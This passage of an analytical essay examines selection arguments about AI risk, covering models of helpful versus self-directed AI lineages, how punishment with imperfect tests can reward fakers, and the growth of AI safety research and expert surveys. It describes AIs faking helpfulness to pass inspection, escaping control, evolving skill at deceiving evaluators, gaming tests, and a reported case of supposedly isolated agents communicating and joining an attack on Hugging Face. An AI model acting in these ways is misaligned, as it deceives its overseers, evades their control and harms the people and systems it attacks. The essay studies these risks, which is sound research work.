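| 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 90% | 70% | 45% | 20% | 0% |
| 80% | 53% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 75% accuracy, self-directed instances receive so much help by mistake that the original lineage has no reason to provide it. Even with perfect accuracy, the effect also disappears once the lineage can restore as much as people can.

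Both conditions could fail without anyone deciding to change them. If the AI population quadrupled while people's total effort stayed the same, each helpful instance would get 0.2 from people instead of 0.8, and the favoured proportion would fall from 60% to zero. Accuracy could decline because checking which AIs have been helpful takes work. People who skip this work may still benefit from it, which can leave those who do it worse off.

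Punishing unhelpful AIs isn't a simple remedy either. In another of the paper's examples, people misjudge one AI in ten. Helping people reduces an AI's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15% and escaping control by 20%. Genuine helpers win only if the penalty cuts an offender's growth by about 12% to 56%. Below that range, AIs do better by ignoring people. Above it, fakers win because they always pass inspection, while honest AIs are sometimes punished by mistake. This complicates Müller and colleagues' demand for absolute control, since strict control with imperfect tests could reward deception.

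A period of control could also make AIs look safer than they will remain. In simulations of what happens after penalties and rewards end, helpful behaviour still averaged at least 87% over the next fifty AI generations. It fell towards a long-run level of between 20% and 48%, typically taking hundreds or thousands of generations to get close.

The advantage of a mixture depends on copies acting independently. If all copies act alike, selection favours either always helping or never helping. In the example, always helping would win until the lineage could restore about 0.37 for itself, compared with 0.8 when copies act independently.

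According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated during a test in July 2026, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. There is no sign that successful agents left more descendants than others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour, but that would be selection within a model's training, not among agents.

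### How often help would be enough

The insurance argument is only modestly reassuring, because its key numbers are unknown and the 20% chance of failure in the example is high. If that chance were 2% and the cost stayed the same, selection would favour at most 8% helpful behaviour, even if people never made mistakes and the AIs depended on them completely. Selection can also favour some help but too little for people to survive, if self-directed AIs do more harm than helpful ones do good.

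Lo and Zhao tested 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. In only 2.4% of them, selection favoured AI that helped people enough to do them more good than harm. This shows that several conditions have to be favourable at once, but it is not a 2.4% chance of survival, because nobody knows how likely the combinations are.

Ordinary payment may matter more than insurance. If people reward helpful AIs enough to offset what they lose by helping, selection favours helping even if nothing ever breaks. This is closer to today's market, where revenue from useful models funds their successors. Adding a reward worth a fifth of an instance's normal growth to the calculations raised the 2.4% to 36.4%.

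This supports Cowen's point that people do the selecting, but only if they reward what is good for them. The model defines help by its effects on people, so a user who prefers a flattering chatbot to a more useful one has made a targeting error. The more often people make such errors, the less selection favours real help.

### AIs that design their successors

Harris drops the assumption that new variants resemble their parents. In his model, each AI is a program on an endlessly branching tree, and the branches are the successors it might design. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, but not which successors it designs. Fitness need not rise, because a program could keep designing worse successors. It does approach its maximum if fitness has a ceiling and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a copy that then copies itself unchanged forever.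 If fitness is the sum of real capability and skill at deceiving human evaluators, both rise under the same conditions to the highest levels the programs can reach. The proof assumes that the two traits evolve independently, and the model leaves out communication between AIs and merging of their code. Lo and Zhao find a similar problem when AIs judge their own improvements against the wrong target, because trying more variants only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgment, which would remove the reward for fooling people, although AIs might still find ways to game the tests. The agents in the token markets became nearly useless at arithmetic even though the payment rule was objective, which is a reason for caution about this remedy.

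## Surveys, publication counts and the growth of the field

Calling the renewed use of selection arguments a revival implies that they make up a larger share of the writing on AI risk than they used to. More papers on them would not establish this, because researchers now write far more about every kind of AI risk.

The number of AI safety papers that use selection arguments can rise because a larger share of papers use them or merely because researchers publish more safety papers. Suppose, for example, that researchers publish 200 safety papers in one year, 10 of which use selection arguments, and 1,600 three years later, 40 of which do. The number using selection arguments has quadrupled, but their share has halved, from 5% to 2.5%. Someone who follows only selection arguments would notice a boom, even though an ordinary reader of safety papers would come across them half as often.

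Citations of Hendrycks's 2023 paper are also an unreliable measure of its standing. If a constant proportion of safety papers cite it, its yearly citations will grow as fast as the field, even if its standing never changes. Some citations come from critics such as Boudry and Friederich.

### How fast the field has grown

The best recent figures for the number of safety papers come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how rarely safety research deals with racial harm. The study used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten leading conferences by main focus, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 160 in 2023 (1.5%), 580 in 2024 (4.0%) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The number of papers making selection arguments would therefore have had to grow eightfold between 2023 and 2025 to remain the same share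 of safety papers.

Some of this growth comes from how Silva defines safety research. Silva counts attacks on language models as safety research, but attacks on narrow image-recognition models as reliability research. When researchers switched from image models to language models, similar work began to count as safety research.

The measured size of the field also depends heavily on how it is defined. Roytburg and Miller used a much broader definition in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had a language model check the matches, and kept 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Silva could match 1,882 of the papers they had classed as safety, and put only 27% of those in the safety category. The share of selection arguments could therefore differ several-fold between two careful studies, and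 a trend is meaningful only if the same definition applies throughout.

The growth also started well before chatbots. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, finds that the number of publications has been rising since 2016. Many of those papers are about making reinforcement learning safe, which has little to do with competition among AI systems.

### The place of selection arguments

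Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of selection arguments in papers or on forums. The closest category in Silva's data is multi-agent safety, which is broader.

| Main topic | Safety papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
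| Agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Multi-agent safety | 19 | 0.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 6 | 0.3% |

Very few papers at these conferences are about multi-agent safety, and probably even fewer use selection arguments. But scheming has fewer papers than multi-agent safety, even though it is one of the most discussed dangers in AI risk writing, so conference paper counts are evidently a poor guide to what worries people who write about catastrophe.

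Silva's counts are an especially poor guide to selection arguments, because they leave out preprints, journals, workshops and forum posts. That excludes Hendrycks's paper, the posts by Christiano and Critch, *The Selfish Machine* and the whole exchange in PNAS. Each paper is also assigned only one main topic, so a paper about people losing influence over the economy might be counted under strategy or ethics.

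Agent foundations is a real case of the problem in the invented example. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, even though the number of papers rose from about six to about eight, because the rest of the field grew much faster. The 2020 share is very imprecise, since there were only 34 safety papers that year, but the drop is too large to be explained by the small sample.

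Selection arguments may also have grown in number while shrinking as a share of the field. The ones from 2023 that later writers still discuss came mainly from Hendrycks, Assadi, and Ely and Szentes. If such works had grown as fast as conference papers on safety, there would have been about 24 in 2025. The well-known ones from that year include *The Selfish Machine*, *Gradual Disempowerment*, *Multi-Agent Risks* and *Moloch's Bargain*, and it is hard to extend the list to 24. A thorough search would find more works in both years, so this is only weak evidence that the share fell.

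### What 53 specialists wanted to fund

Surveys can pick up interest that has not yet produced papers. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 people, most of whom had written notable papers in these areas, and 53 responded.

Respondents chose the categories they knew about and rated each area within them from 1 to 5 on whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They used the same scale to rate whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25.

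Every multi-agent area ranked in the top 30. Measuring and evaluating multi-agent systems came 7th with a score of 18.35, their security came 8th with 18.29, and safety and unexpected behaviour in their interactions came 11th with 17.63. The only other category with all its areas in the top 30 was testing for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

The result is weaker than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas that had too few ratings, so the top 30 came from the remaining 76. Only six or seven people rated each of the three highly ranked multi-agent areas. If one of its seven raters had scored multi-agent evaluation a point lower for importance, it would have fallen from 7th place to 10th. The raters also chose the category themselves, and people tend to think their own specialty deserves money. Responses were anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not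 check for this bias.

The high ratings probably reflect interest that predates the publication of *Multi-Agent Risks* in February 2025, since O'Brien and colleagues drew up their list in late 2024 and contacted most of the specialists that December. But that interest was in testing and securing groups of agents, and none of the three top-ranked areas is about which agents people copy or keep. The survey deliberately left out governance and social questions, so it had no area where specialists could register a fear that automated firms would outgrow cautious ones.

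### What 272 experts feared

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

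For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming sensible and affordable precautions.

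Competitive dynamics ranked second of the 24 risks by severity, though its average of 3.49 out of 5 was level with dangerous capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe. Multi-agent risks and loss of human agency both ranked sixth or lower. Competitive dynamics, multi-agent risks and loss of human agency were all outside the top five when experts of every specialty picked the three risks that concerned them most.

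Competitive dynamics may hold two different positions partly because competition does harm mainly by making other risks worse. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, described it to Burnham as "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Someone with three choices might pick cyberattacks rather than the race that leads companies to release unsafe models. The difference could also come from who did the rating. Only the 68 experts who claimed expertise in competitive dynamics judged its severity, and people may specialise in a risk because it worries them.

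An expert could rate competition as extremely dangerous without accepting any selection argument, so the definitions matter as much as the rankings. Saeri and colleagues defined competitive dynamics as a race in which developers or states hurry and so release unsafe systems. This is a change in behaviour that does not require careful companies to lose ground to careless ones. The words "selection pressures" appear only in the definition of multi-agent risks, in a list with conflict, collusion and cascading failures.

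The experts also expected precautions to cut competition's chance of causing a catastrophe to 7%, one of the largest reductions for any risk. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that competition defeats attempts at control, because the scenario assumed that companies and governments would take the precautions, and selection arguments are largely about why they might not. The project's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, notes that a developer who slows down to invest in safety is at a competitive disadvantage, and suggests that problems of this kind may need competition policy and labour protections as well as safer models.

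Of the 24 risks, loss of human agency is the closest to gradual disempowerment, since it covers people handing key decisions to AI. The five-year limit probably lowered its rating, because the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues describe could take much longer, as could any process that needs many rounds of copying. Saeri and colleagues did cite *Gradual Disempowerment*, but to explain why experts expected power to become concentrated.

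Neither survey can be compared directly with the one from August 2020, which asked researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to say which scenario was responsible. A risk could be the most likely cause of extinction and still do little damage by 2030, or work on it could be a bad use of $10 million. The respondents also differed, since the 2020 survey went to people at organisations working on AI safety and governance, whereas the 272 experts included specialists in privacy, discrimination and fraud. Repeating the 2020 questions, with the production web and gradual disempowerment added as options, would show more clearly whether opinion had changed than either of the later surveys does.

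### Who joined

By rough estimates, about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. The number of technical researchers doubled from 300 to 600, while the number of people doing other work, such as policy and governance, rose from 100 to 500.

This uneven growth could raise the share of people in the field who use selection arguments even if nobody changed their mind. If, to use invented rates, one in 50 non-technical workers and one in 200 technical researchers used these arguments, the expected number of users would rise from 3.5 to 13, and their share of the field from 0.9% to 1.2%. A rising share is therefore weak evidence of persuasion unless one also knows who joined the field.

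The number of people working full-time on safety less than tripled in three years, while the number of conference papers on safety grew eightfold in two. Many of the extra papers probably came from machine-learning researchers who do not work on safety full-time. Silva found that 97% of safety papers appeared at conferences on machine learning and language processing, and that only about 1% studied people. Of the specialists who told O'Brien and colleagues about their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science, and 7% in policy or governance. A typical newcomer from machine learning would test or modify a model, and would have little reason to write about how firms or AI populations change over time.

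Funding has mostly followed the same pattern. The grants that O'Brien and colleagues mention, from funders including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid largely for forecasting model capabilities and for testing or controlling models. Open Philanthropy gave $25 million for tests of how well agents do realistic tasks. But O'Brien and colleagues recommended that funders also pay for environments where many agents can be tested together, which would make experiments on selection easier.

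Far fewer economists and biologists have joined the debate, and there is no good count of them. The economists who have modelled selection among AIs include Ely, Szentes and Lo, and the biologists include Müller, Szathmáry and Rainey. The topic is small enough for a few people to transform it, and they supplied equations and biological examples that writers on AI risk had lacked. But half a dozen newcomers would not show up in a survey of the field.

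### The case that the revival is small

People who write about selection don't think it has become a major topic. In Quillette in May 2026, Boudry wrote that evolution by natural selection gets "surprisingly little attention" in the debate about catastrophic AI risk. He observed that even people who imagine selfish, dominant AIs usually explain them by instrumental convergence. He found this strange because instrumental convergence relies on disputed assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

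This is one philosopher's impression, and authors often describe their own subject as neglected. But Boudry's opponents in the PNAS dispute had the same impression. Assadi also found "relatively few" long treatments of evolutionary futures in 2023, and authors were still complaining of neglect after three years of supposed revival.

One could object that Boudry was looking for the wrong words, since Critch's production web and much of *Gradual Disempowerment* concern competition between firms or states, and neither is presented mainly as a theory of natural selection. The revival is large if it includes everyone who worries about an AI race, as the second-place ranking of competitive dynamics suggests, but small if it includes only arguments about which systems get copied, kept or funded. The wider count is misleading because it includes people who think that competition makes companies careless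 but have no view about what spreads.

### What the explanations predict

The possible explanations for the revival predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Share of safety writing | Timing | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole field grew | Steady | Rises along with other topics | A cross-section of the field |
| Researchers changed their focus | Rises | Follows influential papers, new organisations or grants | Often connected, citing one another |
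| New evidence persuaded people | Rises | Follows particular events or data | Include outsiders and former sceptics |

The growth of the field does not explain how the revival started, since Christiano, Critch and Hendrycks all wrote before the big jump in safety papers between 2023 and 2024. Growth could easily explain much of the increase in selection arguments after that, because a field with eight times as many papers will produce more on almost any topic.

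The other two explanations both predict a rising share, but no figures show one. The little evidence available suggests that the share stayed low and may have fallen. Authorship fits a change of focus better than new evidence, since the 2025 reports had overlapping authors and much of the later work responds to Hendrycks. New evidence better explains the biologists' involvement, because they came from outside the field and cited recent advances in AI, although they had also read Hendrycks.

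A proper count is feasible. Researchers could use language models to screen a random sample of papers, preprints and forum posts from each year for texts that predict AI systems' traits from which systems spread, and check some of the results by hand. Keyword searches would not work well, because "selection" and "evolution" have several technical meanings in machine learning and Critch's post hardly uses either word. If the true share of texts making such predictions doubled from 1% to 2%, a sample of about 2,300 texts from each of two years would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Silva's models screened about fifteen times as many abstracts as the two samples combined. Recording which events and data each text relies on would also help distinguish a change of focus from a response to evidence.
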